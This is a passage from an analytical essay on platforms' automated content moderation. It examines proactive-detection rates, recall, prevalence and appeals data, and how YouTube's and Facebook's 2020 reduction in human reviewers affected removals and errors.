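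A platform that raises its removal threshold, as Meta did in 2025, acts as though wrongful removals had become more harmful or human reviews cheaper.

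## Automated removal in platforms' published reports

Platforms keep their thresholds secret, but since 2018 the largest ones have published how many posts they remove and what share of those their own systems found before users reported them. This share, called the proactive rate, leaves out violations the platform missed and does not show whether software or a person decided each removal. Journalists and politicians have still often taken it as proof that software catches nearly everything harmful.

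### The first reports, in 2018

YouTube published its first report in April 2018. According to YouTube's *More information, faster removals, more people*, the company removed over 8 million videos in the last quarter of 2017, mostly spam or adult content, and machines were the first to flag 6.7 million of them. That figure counts videos that machines detected and flagged for review, and YouTube wrote that machine learning had led to more people reviewing content. Users flagged videos more than 30 million times that quarter, but people were the first to flag only about 1.6 million of the removed videos. Many of the users' flags must have been for the same videos, for videos that software had already flagged, or for videos that YouTube left up.

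Facebook followed a month later, and EFF, a digital-rights group, called the publication a sea change. Rosen (2018), in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*, gave a separate rate for each rule. In the first quarter of 2018, Facebook's technology found almost all of the 837 million pieces of spam that the company removed, 96% of 21 million pieces of nudity and sexual activity, and 86% of 3.5 million pieces of graphic violence, but only 38% of 2.5 million pieces of hate speech. Spam made up so much of the total that a single rate for all four categories would have been 99.7%. These figures also measure detection. Rosen wrote that the hate speech technology still didn't work well and that review teams had to check what it flagged.

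### The rates from 2017 to 2026

The best-documented series is Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, put the rate at 23.6% for the end of 2017 and about 95% three years later. AdExchanger gave 88.8% for the first quarter of 2020 and 95% for the second, Fortune (2021) listed 97.1%, and Rosen wrote in October 2021 that the rate was above 97%.

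Google's log of corrections, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, still lists YouTube's early totals. Google had mistakenly counted some automated copyright removals and later revised the totals, so the true early shares were probably a little lower than those below. For a later quarter, Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* lists 9,126,392 automated first detections among 9,456,987 removed videos. Kashmir Reader's *India leads global list of YouTube takedowns as removals surge 32%* gives the same totals and dates them to the end of 2024. The latest figures come from Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*.

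| Period | Facebook: removed hate speech that the company found before a user report | YouTube: removed videos that software flagged first |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | 23.6% | 80.7% |
| January–March 2018 | 38% | 72.1% |
| April–June 2018 | – | 87.6% |
| January–March 2020 | 88.8% | – |
| April–June 2020 | 95% | – |
| April 2021 (publication date) | 97.1% | – |
| October 2021 (publication date) | over 97% | – |
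| October–December 2024 | – | 96.5% |
| April–June 2026 | – | 98.6% |

Every percentage in the table measures detection, but allAfrica's *TikTok Removes 750,000 Videos in Kenya Over Content Violations* describes TikTok's 97.4% for the second quarter of 2026 as the share of removals that automated systems accounted for, which is closer to a measure of decisions.

YouTube's share also excludes videos it removes by closing a whole channel. In the second quarter of 2026, YouTube removed 86.68 million videos this way and 11.15 million individually. The 98.6% therefore covers about one in nine of the videos removed.

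Meta has given Facebook's proactive rate less attention since 2025. Its report for the first half of 2026 opens with precision (about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram) and prevalence. Meta still publishes a proactive rate for each rule and uses the measure when announcing results on fraud. In March 2026, it wrote that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

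The rate has fallen for some rules. Social Media Today noted that in the second quarter of 2025 Meta found less bullying and harassment before users reported it, and also took less action on hateful content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* linked the drop in removals to Meta's decision to stop searching proactively for violations of all but its most serious rules. A lower rate after such a decision doesn't mean the classifiers got worse.

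Meta's proactive detection rates from different years aren't fully comparable, because the company no longer counts a post as proactively detected if a user reports it between detection and removal.

### How the rate can rise while recall falls

Let S be the number of violations that a platform removes after its software finds them, U the number it removes after users report them, and V the number of all violations. If every removal is correct, then

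proactive rate = S / (S + U)

recall = (S + U) / V

If a platform acts on fewer user reports and its own detection stays the same, its proactive rate (the share of removed posts that it found before users reported them) rises, but its recall (the share of all violating posts that it removes) falls.

| Situation | Removed after software found them | Removed after user reports | Proactive rate | Recall |
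|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 600 | 40% | 10% |
| The platform reviews few complaints | 400 | 20 | 95% | 4.2% |
| The platform improves its software instead | 4,000 | 600 | 87% | 46% |

Reviewing fewer complaints more than doubles the rate, even though the software hasn't changed and more hate speech stays up. Of the two platforms, the one with much better software removes eleven times as much hate speech but has the lower rate.

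Wrongful removals also raise the rate. If the platform at the starting point lowered its removal threshold and its software took down another 1,000 posts, all harmless and unreported, the rate would rise from 40% to 70%. Recall would stay at 10%, and half of all removals would be mistakes.

Facebook may have benefited from the first of these effects. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents about the company's moderation. According to ProPakistani's summary, Facebook had cut human review of hate speech complaints two years earlier and made other changes that led to fewer complaints, which made its software look more effective than it was.

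By a rough calculation from the published counts, the drop in removals after user reports explains little of the rise in the share of hate speech found by software. In the first quarter of 2018, Facebook removed 2.5 million pieces of hate speech, of which software found about 950,000, or 38%, and users reported the other 1.55 million. In the third quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces, according to Makhijani and colleagues. Software found 95% of these, or 21 million, and users reported 1.1 million. If the number removed after user reports had stayed at 1.55 million, software's share would still have reached 93%.

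Most of the rise therefore came from software finding about 22 times as much. The cut in human review could explain a large part of the rise only if removals after user reports would otherwise have grown severalfold, because it would have taken more than 5 million of them to keep the rate down to 80%. The additional detections may not all be progress, since Facebook had widened its definition of hate speech in the meantime, for instance to include depictions of blackface, and the counts don't show how many removals were wrong.

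On YouTube, the fall in human flags contributed more to software's rising share of first flags on removed videos than the increase in software flags did. Between the end of 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of removed videos that software flagged first rose from 6.7 million to 11.0 million a quarter, while the number that people flagged first fell from 1.6 million to 154,000. The fall in human flags alone would have raised software's share from 81% to 98%, compared with 87% from the increase in software flags alone.

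One favourable explanation is that software now catches videos before anyone can report them. Users may also report less, or YouTube may remove less of what they report. If software were simply getting faster, one would expect a larger share of removed videos to have no views, but YouTube's figures show a fall. In late 2017, 76% of the removed videos that machines flagged first had no views. In late 2024, 55% of all removed videos had none, so the figure for machine-flagged videos was at most 57%. This is only weak evidence of slower detection, because the kinds of video removed also changed. Spam and adult content made up most removals in the first report, whereas child safety accounted for 54% in late 2024.

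### What Facebook's staff estimated in 2021

Facebook's own staff had tried to estimate recall. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the US securities regulator. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes one document in which staff estimated that Facebook deleted less than 5% of the hate speech posted, and called even this optimistic. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* gives a longer excerpt, which adds that earlier and more rigorous estimates were closer to 3%, and that the figure for violence and incitement was around 0.6%.

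Another document estimated that Facebook acted against about 2% of hate speech, and its author doubted that the company could exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In Afghanistan the share was 0.23%. A 2021 study quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower* estimated that Facebook acted against 3–5% of hate speech "despite being the best in the world at it".

A platform can have a recall of 5% and a proactive rate of 95% at the same time. In Kissane's example, Facebook removes 100 of 2,000 hateful posts, and software finds 95 of those 100. The software has therefore found 4.75% of the hate speech on the platform. Kissane describes the 95 posts as removed automatically, but the proactive rate doesn't show this, since reviewers may have decided to remove some or all of them.

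News outlets made a larger mistake by treating the share of removed content that software flagged as a share of all such content on the platform. Ars Technica, in one of several examples that Kissane collected, reported that algorithms caught about 95% of hate speech on Facebook before anyone could report it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, also confused the two. In April 2018 he told US senators that software flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content that Facebook took down. A day later, he told a House committee that it flagged 99% of such content in Facebook's systems.

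The internal estimates also have weaknesses. The public excerpts don't explain how staff arrived at them, and Kissane points out that Haugen's lawyers chose passages that contradict the company's public statements. Accounts disagree about what the 3–5% measures. In Kissane's excerpt it is a share of the hate speech posted, while OODA Loop, summarising the Wall Street Journal, describes it as a share of the views that hate speech received. The two shares could differ a lot, because a platform that removes widely shared posts first might take down 4% of hateful posts but prevent a far larger share of the views. On either reading, Facebook's systems left most hate speech up.

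If the 22.1 million pieces in the third quarter of 2020 were 3–5% of all hate speech, users made roughly 440–740 million hateful posts and comments in those three months.

One of the leaked memos described the usual method as paying people to label 100,000 pieces of content, training a classifier on them and automatically deleting posts at 95% precision. Its author thought this would never "make much of a dent". At that precision, software can delete only the posts with the highest classifier scores, and most hate speech probably scores lower.

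Facebook's handling of those lower-scoring posts is less clear. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021), the documents indicated that the company showed these posts to fewer people without flagging them for further scrutiny. Rosen wrote that Facebook also used technology to flag content for more review. Both accounts could be true of different posts, but if Facebook often limited a post's reach without flagging it, far fewer of its uncertain posts were sent for review than the simple two-threshold model suggests.

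### Prevalence as the better measure

Facebook rejected the conclusion that its technology was inadequate. In his reply to the leaks, Rosen argued that it was wrong to focus on removals, because the company also limited the distribution of suspect posts and stopped recommending groups and pages that regularly published them. The company preferred to be judged on prevalence, which had fallen to 0.05% of views from 0.10–0.11% in its first published estimate, for the third quarter of 2020.

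Prevalence is the better measure of what users encounter because it is weighted by views, but it doesn't refute the internal estimates. If Facebook removed a random 5% of hateful posts before anyone saw them and did nothing else, prevalence would fall from 0.053% to 0.050%.

If the internal estimates were about right, ordinary removals can't have halved prevalence in three quarters. Facebook may have removed the most widely seen posts first or limited the reach of more hateful posts, or users may have posted less hate speech. Rosen credited improved AI systems with a significant portion of the drop but didn't break it down further. Limiting reach also causes mistakes that are hard to see from outside. If Facebook shows a harmless post to fewer people because a classifier wrongly suspects it, the error affects neither prevalence nor the proactive rate, and the post's author may never notice.

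A global average can also hide a local failure. If prevalence were 0.04% in places that account for 99% of views and 1% in a country that accounts for the rest, the overall figure would still be about 0.05%. The leaked documents suggest that such differences existed. According to one quoted by CBS News, Facebook lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, so much anti-Muslim content was never flagged or acted on.

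The proactive rate can be most misleading where few people report posts, because it approaches 100% there even if the software finds very little. Kantor noted that people in areas with lower digital literacy may be less aware that they can report a post. According to Kissane, Facebook claimed a rate of 98% for hate speech in Myanmar in 2021, higher than the 95% it had given for the whole world a year before.

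Facebook also promised an independent audit of its metrics by the accounting firm EY. An auditor can confirm that the company calculated its proactive rate correctly, but the 97% figure would still cover only content that Facebook removed.

### Who makes the decision

Neither the proactive rate nor prevalence measures how often software removes a post on its own. Kantor wrote that Facebook often let AI act on straightforward cases and left nuanced ones to reviewers, whether software or a user had found the post. Of 100 removals with a proactive rate of 95%, software might therefore have decided any number from none to all 100.

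When Axios asked Meta how many user reports never reach a human moderator, for *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), the company declined to answer. It said only that whether a person reviews a report depends on criteria such as how serious the threat is likely to be and how many people are likely to see the post.

YouTube's report doesn't give the number of automated decisions either, though its breakdown by rule offers a few clues. The company names spam and re-uploads as things it removes automatically. Spam can't explain much of the total, since the category that covers spam and scams made up only 1% of individually removed videos in late 2024. YouTube mostly deals with spammers by closing their channels. Re-uploads could explain far more, because YouTube files each one under the same rule as the original. The published figures don't show how many of the 5.1 million child-safety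 removals that quarter were copies of known videos. If a large part were copies, software made those decisions by matching files, but if most were new videos, reviewers probably made many of the decisions.

European law now requires platforms to report detection separately from decisions. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, obliges companies to publish reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, these reports must cover the purposes of automated tools, their accuracy and their possible rate of error. The largest platforms must report every six months and also state how many people they assign to moderation for each official EU language. Those staffing figures let readers compare changes in automation with changes in the workforce, which they could not do with a proactive rate. In 2026 companies began to use common templates for these reports, which makes platforms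 easier to compare.

Online platforms other than small ones must also send the European Commission an explanation of each decision to restrict content, and the Commission publishes these in a database. One field records whether software detected the content, and another records whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated. "Partly automated" is the hardest value to interpret because it could describe either a reviewer confirming a classifier's suggestion or software applying a reviewer's earlier decision to a near-copy.

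In the invented example of a million posts, the platform with reviewers would submit 10,000 entries. All would show automated detection, and 4,000 would show a fully automated decision. The database would omit the 1,972 violations that stayed up, and the entries for the 120 wrongful removals would look like all the others.

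## YouTube in 2020: more removals with fewer reviewers

On 16 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, YouTube announced that it was reducing staff in some offices and that software would start removing some videos without human review. Until then, software had mostly flagged videos, and people had decided whether to take them down. The company warned that it would remove some videos that broke no rule and that appeals would take longer. Some unreviewed videos would stay up but might not appear in search, on the homepage or in recommendations. A few days later, YouTube was shipping laptops around the world so that contractors could work from home where possible.

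### The choice YouTube made

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), published with the figures for the second quarter, describes two options. YouTube could remove only as much as its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations up. Or it could let software "cast a wider net" and quickly take down unchecked videos, including some harmless ones. YouTube chose the second option, which corresponds to lowering the removal threshold when the reviewers leave in the example of a million posts.

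YouTube accepted the most mistakes in two areas, violent extremism and child safety. Besides abuse, child safety includes dares and challenges that people post innocently but that might endanger minors.

To limit the harm to creators whose videos were wrongly removed, YouTube decided not to issue strikes for videos it removed without human review, unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. Strikes penalize the whole channel. According to YouTube, the first stops a creator from posting for a week, the second for two weeks, and a third within 90 days closes the channel.

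Both decisions lower the best threshold for removal. In the earlier example, that threshold was one third without reviewers. If waiving the strike halves the harm of a wrongful removal, from 5 units to 2.5, the threshold drops to 0.20. If a missed child safety violation also does 40 units of harm instead of 10, it drops to about 0.06. YouTube has never published its thresholds, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

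YouTube also put extra resources into appeals, which moved part of the human check from before a removal to after it. This saves a lot of work. YouTube's reviewers check millions of software-flagged videos in an ordinary quarter, compared with about 325,000 appeals in the second quarter of 2020, half of which revealed a mistake. But an appeal helps only creators who file one, and the video stays down in the meantime. Appeals also produce fewer of the reviewer decisions that YouTube relies on to correct its classifiers, and those decisions cover only the small, unrepresentative set of removals that someone disputes.

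### Where the extra removals came from

YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos from April to June 2020, more than in any previous quarter. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports 6.1 million removals in the first quarter, which makes the increase 87%. YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled. That would fit the first-quarter figure of 5.6 million in TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, but not the more widely reported 6.1 million.

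Comparing with the first quarter also makes the increase look larger, because removals were low that winter. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) compares the record with the 8,988,500 videos that YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2019, when it had its full staff. The rise from that quarter is 27%. These counts also don't adjust for the number of uploads, which may well have grown while people were stuck at home.

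Still, the increase was steepest in the areas where YouTube had said it would be. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason, with 3.8 million removals, about a third of the total. YouTube said that removals of suspected violations in the two areas together had more than tripled, while TheWrap reported that child-safety removals had only doubled. By either account, the two areas explain roughly half to three fifths of the 5.3 million extra removals, so YouTube must have removed videos more readily in other areas too, or there were more violations to find.

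Software was the first to flag 10,849,634 of the removed videos, according to MyJoyOnline (2020). People, including ordinary users, NGOs and government agencies, were the first to flag the other 552,000 or so. A year earlier that figure was roughly 1.1 million, based on YouTube's statement that software first flagged just over 87% of 9 million removed videos. The drop may have occurred because software reached more of these videos before anyone reported them. It may also have occurred because YouTube acts on a user's flag only after a person has reviewed the video, and it had fewer reviewers. Users flagged videos more than 15.5 million times in the 2020 quarter. While YouTube was removing too many of the videos its software suspected, it could also have been leaving up more of the videos its users reported.

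YouTube's Violative View Rate can't settle this, because the shortage of reviewers also affected the measurement. In the last two weeks of March and the first two of April, YouTube didn't have enough raters to label the whole sample of viewed videos, and it cautions that the data for part of that period may not be representative.

Comment removals are even harder to assess, because YouTube's appeals figures cover only videos. YouTube removed 2.1 billion comments in the second quarter, up from 694 million in the first. In May 2020 it admitted to at least one error, the automatic deletion of comments containing certain phrases critical of the Chinese Communist Party, which it blamed on a fault in its enforcement systems.

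### Twice the appeals, four times the reinstatements

Appeals rose from 165,941 in the first quarter to 325,439 in the second, and reinstated videos rose from about 41,000 to about 161,000. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* says that YouTube reinstated double the amount of appealed content, while TheWrap and Tubefilter say it reinstated four times as many videos.

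Twice as many creators appealed, and appeals were twice as likely to succeed, so the number of reinstated videos quadrupled. YouTube's wording probably caused the confusion between this number and the success rate, because the company described the rate's rise from 25% to 50% of appeals as a change in "the number of videos reinstated on appeal."

The table below adds a quarter from before the pandemic, which Tubefilter (2020) reported, and a much later one from Google's *Transparency Report*.

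| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Oct–Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Appeals | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Overturn rate | 22% | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

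The columns aren't perfectly comparable. In June 2020 Google changed how it counted appeals and corrected its reinstatement figures for late 2019, which Tubefilter had already reported. The first quarter of 2020 includes about two weeks under the new policy. Because creators have 30 days to appeal, some of the videos YouTube reinstated in the second quarter had been removed in the first. These differences can't plausibly explain a doubling of the overturn rate. In March 2020 YouTube's creator liaison, Matt Koval, had defended the earlier 22% rate as roughly in line with Reddit's 19.2% and Facebook's 24.2%, but three months later YouTube's rate was far above both.

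### How many removals were mistakes

On appeal, YouTube reversed 161,000 of the quarter's removals (1.4%) and upheld about 164,000 (another 1.4%). Nobody appealed the remaining 97%. If YouTube judged the appeals correctly, these counts alone show only that between 1.4% and 98.6% of removals were wrongful.

The true rate was probably well above the minimum. YouTube says its reviewers clear "millions" of software-flagged videos each quarter. If that means at least two million, then in a quarter with six million removals, at least 25% of the flagged videos were harmless. Some reviewers were still working in the spring of 2020, so YouTube didn't remove everything its software flagged, but it was removing many videos of the kind reviewers used to clear.

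How far above the minimum depends on how many wronged creators bothered to appeal:

| Share of wronged creators who appealed | Wrongful removals, Jan–Mar 2020 | Wrongful removals, Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82,000 (1.3%) | 322,000 (2.8%) |
| 20% | 205,000 (3.4%) | 805,000 (7.1%) |
| 10% | 410,000 (6.7%) | 1.6 million (14%) |
| 5% | 820,000 (13%) | 3.2 million (28%) |

If the same share of wronged creators appealed in both quarters, wrongful removals quadrupled, whichever row is right. But the share may have fallen, because YouTube had taken away one of the main reasons to appeal. A creator with a strike risks losing the channel, while one who loses a single video without a strike may not bother to appeal, particularly after YouTube has warned that appeals will be slow. If 20% of wronged creators appealed in the first quarter and 10% in the second, wrongful removals rose from 205,000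 to 1.6 million, nearly eightfold.

The counts give some evidence that people became less likely to appeal. Unsuccessful appeals fell from about 20 to about 14 per 1,000 removals. This could also have happened because a much smaller share of removals were correct, so fewer people had a bad case to bring. But if that were the whole explanation, and wronged creators and rule-breakers were each as likely to appeal as before, the published figures would imply that 21% of removals were wrong in the first quarter and 44% in the second. The first-quarter rate seems too high, since reviewers were at work for most of that quarter. If both groups instead became a fifth less likely to appeal, the same calculation gives error rates of 7% and 18%, or about two million wrongful removals in the second quarter.

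A modest change in people's willingness to appeal therefore cuts the estimate by more than half, and that willingness can't be measured from the published figures. The mix of videos had also changed, and someone who loses a clip of a playground dare may be less inclined to appeal than someone who makes a living from a channel, with or without a strike. Comparisons with other periods don't isolate the effect of strikes either. Creators appealed 5.1% of removals in late 2024, which would fit the idea that strikes prompt appeals, but only 1.9% in late 2019, when strikes also applied.

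The appeals figures support YouTube's own statement that accuracy fell. The overturn rate could have doubled without a fall in accuracy only if wronged creators had become much more willing to appeal relative to rule-breakers, and it's hard to see why removing the strike would cause that.

### The partial return of reviewers

In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers. He said machines couldn't be as precise as people, and that YouTube had chosen to protect users even if this meant a "slightly higher number of videos coming down". The increase was larger than his description suggests, at 5.3 million videos in a quarter.

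YouTube had predicted the extra mistakes in March and had chosen them over the alternative, so MyJoyOnline seems a little unfair in calling the interview an admission of failure. In its account of the second quarter, YouTube had already said that as reviewers became able to work again, it was sending them to the areas where they would have the most impact. Facebook had also sent reviewers home but removed less of several kinds of content, so losing staff didn't automatically lead to over-removal.

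Mohan also defended the software, saying that more than half of the 11 million videos were removed before anyone had watched them and over 80% had fewer than 10 views. The share with no views had been higher in 2019 among removed videos that software had flagged first, at 80.5% in the second quarter and 64.7% in the fourth. Axios reports that 42% of all videos removed in the second quarter of 2020 had no views, but its three categories add up to only 90%. A figure of 52% would bring the total to 100% and match Mohan's statement. If 52% is correct, YouTube removed about 5.9 million unwatched videos, compared with at least 6.3 million a year before. All of the growth in removals over the year would then have come from videos that someone had already watched, which at least doubled to 5.5 million. Removing those could still prevent later views.

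The return was also incomplete. In April 2021, more than a year after the first announcement, YouTube (2021) wrote that, because infections were rising in some parts of the world, it would "continue to rely more on technology" to find and remove videos.

Removals later fell well below the 2020 record. YouTube reported 4.4 million in the second quarter of 2022 and 5.6 million in the last quarter of that year (YouTube, 2023). By late 2024 they had climbed back to 9.5 million. Reinstatements rose from 26,483 in the third quarter of 2023 to about 72,000 in late 2024, less than half the number in the spring of 2020. Creators filed about 50% more appeals in late 2024 than they had that spring but won only 15% of them. YouTube's software may have become more accurate, reviewers may again be catching the software's mistakes before a removal, or creators may now appeal weaker cases.

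## Facebook and Instagram in 2020: uneven enforcement and suspended appeals

Facebook, which also owns Instagram, sent its reviewers home in the same week as YouTube. On 16 March 2020, Facebook (2020) announced that all contract content reviewers would leave the office over the next few days, on full pay. It expected slower responses and more mistakes, but no "noticeable" effect on users. By 19 March it was warning that it would leave some user reports unreviewed and probably would not give removed posts a second review.

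### Which work stayed with people

Some review work was hard to do from home. In Facebook's *March 18 2020 Press Call Transcript* (2020), Mark Zuckerberg said that reviewers in the office had mental health support and compulsory breaks, which Facebook would struggle to guarantee for contractors at home. The NZ Herald reports that the work also involved looking at people's private accounts.

Facebook moved the most sensitive categories to full-time employees, starting with suicide and self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism, and soon adding harmful content about COVID-19. Zuckerberg worried that isolation would make more people depressed, so he wanted more staff than before on suicide and self-injury. He accepted that categories with less immediate physical danger would get less attention.

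He also told reporters that they could look up each category's proactive rate and expect enforcement to miss more content where the rate was low. Enforcement against terrorist content, with a proactive rate of 98–99%, should hold up fairly well in the short run, although the classifiers would get worse over time without new training data.

Twitter (2020) also increased its use of automation on 16 March and warned that software could lack the context its teams brought. It promised not to permanently suspend any account on the basis of automated systems alone, and to add human checks where they would have the most impact. Like YouTube's decision not to issue strikes, the promise on suspensions limited the damage from each mistake. Facebook set no such limit in its announcement of 19 March, and said automated systems would do more of the work of disabling accounts as well as removing posts.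 By January 2021 Twitter had removed 8,493 tweets under its COVID-19 rules and challenged 11.5 million accounts, but it published these figures without an error rate, so they don't show how well its policy worked.

Facebook brought its reviewers back gradually. In April it planned to return a small number of volunteers to offices, and by August most reviewers were online again from home. When a reporter asked how far human review had fallen, Rosen had no exact numbers. Reviewers still had to be in an office to handle the most graphic material. In November the contractor CPL said that its employees' work for Facebook could not be done from home (Michigan Public, 2020).

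### The blocked news links

On 17 March, a day after the announcement, Facebook users complained that they couldn't post links to news stories about school closures and other effects of the virus. *Facebook bug causes legitimate coronavirus posts to be marked as spam* (Paul, 2020) reported complaints from Instagram users too. The timing made the staffing change an obvious possible cause, and BGR's *Facebook Fixed The Bug That Blocked Genuine Coronavirus Pandemic Articles* (2020) quotes the suspicion that machine learning was "going nuts with less human oversight".

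Rosen blamed a bug in an anti-spam system that removes links to abusive websites, and said it was unrelated to changes in the moderation workforce. Later that day, according to Associated Press' *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020), he announced that Facebook had restored all the affected posts, including many on topics other than the coronavirus.

His explanation is plausible, though no outsider has confirmed it. Facebook had said the evening before that contractors would leave over the course of the week, so many were probably still at work, and blocking links doesn't normally require a reviewer. The incident is poor evidence about the effects of losing reviewers, but it does show how people notice such faults. This one affected news links that huge numbers of people were sharing, so complaints came quickly and Facebook could reverse the whole batch. A fault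 affecting a few thousand posts in a less widely spoken language might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What Facebook acted on that spring

*Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) contains the first figures for a full quarter with fewer reviewers. The table combines them with figures from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* and from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). A dash means the November announcement gave no figure.

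| Millions of items acted on | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Change | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 | 22.5 | +134% | 22.1 |
| Facebook: terrorism | 6.3 | 8.7 | +38% | – |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 | 9.5 | +10% | 12.4 |
| Facebook: organised hate | 4.7 | 4.0 | −15% | – |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 | 15.1 | −41% | 19.2 |
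| Facebook: suicide and self-injury | 1.7 | 0.91 | −46% | – |
| Instagram: hate speech | 0.81 | 3.3 | +308% | 6.5 |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | about 1.0 | 0.48 | −52% | 1.0 |
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 | 0.28 | −79% | 1.3 |

Zuckerberg was right about terrorism, but his method failed badly for hate speech on Instagram. Software had found only 45% of the hate speech that Instagram acted on in the first quarter, so by his method, hate speech should have been one of the worst-hit categories. Instead, enforcement against it quadrupled. Enforcement fell most steeply for suicide and self-injury, the category where he had wanted extra staff.

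### Why some categories depended on people

Rosen said that Facebook relied heavily on people to review suicide, self-injury and child exploitation content. Reviewers' decisions also improved the technology that finds and removes identical or near-identical copies. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), from the day of the August report, he described automation as a way to apply one reviewer's decision to many more pieces of content.

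This makes enforcement very sensitive to staffing. Suppose reviewers identify 1,000 new self-injury images a week and software removes 20 copies of each. People make 1,000 of the 21,000 removals, or under 5%. If half the reviewers leave and the rest identify 500 images, total removals also fall by half, to 10,500, even though the software works as well as before. The proactive rate would be at least 95% in both weeks, because software found all the copies. A high proactive rate therefore doesn't mean that a category doesn't need reviewers. The drop would be slower where people mostly repost old images, because the software can still match those.

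Facebook's hate speech classifiers could sometimes act without human review. The company expanded its automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian in the first quarter and in English, Spanish and Burmese in the second. Between those quarters, the hate speech on Facebook that software found before users reported it rose from about 8.5 million items to 21.3 million, while the number acted on after user reports stayed at 1.1–1.2 million. This fits Rosen's claim that the expanded automation caused most of the overall increase.

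A French reporter asked whether there was more hate speech because so many people were stuck at home. Rosen replied that automation accounted for the increase in removals. Action on user reports held steady, though one would expect it to rise if the amount of hate speech had more than doubled. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Facebook was also leaving some reports unread. Facebook's estimates of the prevalence of hate speech begin only with the third quarter, so they can't show whether it had become more common. Facebook's new ban on blackface doesn't explain the jump in removals, because Facebook announced the rule in August and wasn't yet enforcing it.

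Much hate speech is text, so it was also more practical to review at home than self-injury content. Facebook didn't want people looking at graphic images with their families around, so reviewers may have returned to hate speech sooner. Rosen credited returning reviewers, along with better technology, for the rise in action on bullying and harassment. The published figures don't separate the two causes, so they can't show how well the hate speech classifiers would have performed if no reviewers had returned.

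Neither explanation fits every row of the table. Action on child nudity and sexual exploitation fell by half on Instagram but rose on Facebook, even though the two apps share a parent company and had the same shortage of reviewers. Rosen didn't explain the difference. He also didn't mention in his August announcement that Facebook acted on 10 million fewer items of violent and graphic content, the largest drop by number.

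Work on the software took reviewers' time away from enforcement. According to Makhijani and colleagues, Facebook has to divide reviewers' hours between labelling content to train its models and enforcing its rules. Rosen said that in 2020 the company kept reviewers focused on measuring and improving its automated systems as well as on the most harmful reports. Facebook may therefore have deliberately given up some enforcement to avoid the decline in classifier quality that Zuckerberg had predicted.

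### Missed violations and the recovery

Fewer removals don't necessarily mean more missed violations, since people may have posted less violating content. The number of suicide and self-injury items Facebook acted on had already fallen from 5 million in late 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and the reviewers were absent for only the last two weeks of that quarter. Something else must have caused most of that fall, and that cause may have continued into the spring.

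The evidence that a shortage of reviewers reduced enforcement is stronger for Instagram. Action on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.3 million items to 0.28 million, then returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter as reviewers came back. Action on child exploitation content followed the same pattern. The shortage explains these changes much better than a sudden, temporary fall in harmful posts.

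If people posted about as much suicide and self-injury content as before, Instagram failed to act on about 0.6 million to 1 million such items in the second quarter of 2020. The higher estimate uses the first quarter of 2020 as a baseline. The lower uses the last two quarters of 2019, when Instagram acted on 0.85–0.90 million items per quarter, according to Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020). Instagram may have acted on some of the missed items later, since the third-quarter total includes action on older posts. The harm was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Facebook prioritized the worst content, such as live videos.

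Prevalence data for that quarter were of little help in determining whether users saw more of this material. In the same data sheet, Facebook puts suicide and self-injury content at less than 0.05% of views on both apps, which would still hold if the share had risen from 0.01% to 0.04%. Facebook had no estimate for violent and graphic content or adult nudity because it had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it.

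Other categories didn't return to their old levels. Action on violent and graphic content on Facebook recovered less than half of its earlier drop. Action on hate speech stayed near its new high on Facebook and doubled again on Instagram. Rosen had said in August that the pandemic sped up a reorganisation already under way, in which software made more of the first decisions. There was therefore little reason to expect Facebook to reverse the change when staff returned.

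### How Facebook lost its appeals figures

Before March 2020, someone whose post was removed could normally ask Facebook to review it again. During the reviewer shortage, many people could only say that they disagreed. In a document published by the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Facebook calls these options "Request Review" and "Disagree with Decision". The second option only gave Facebook feedback, which it said it would monitor to improve its accuracy.

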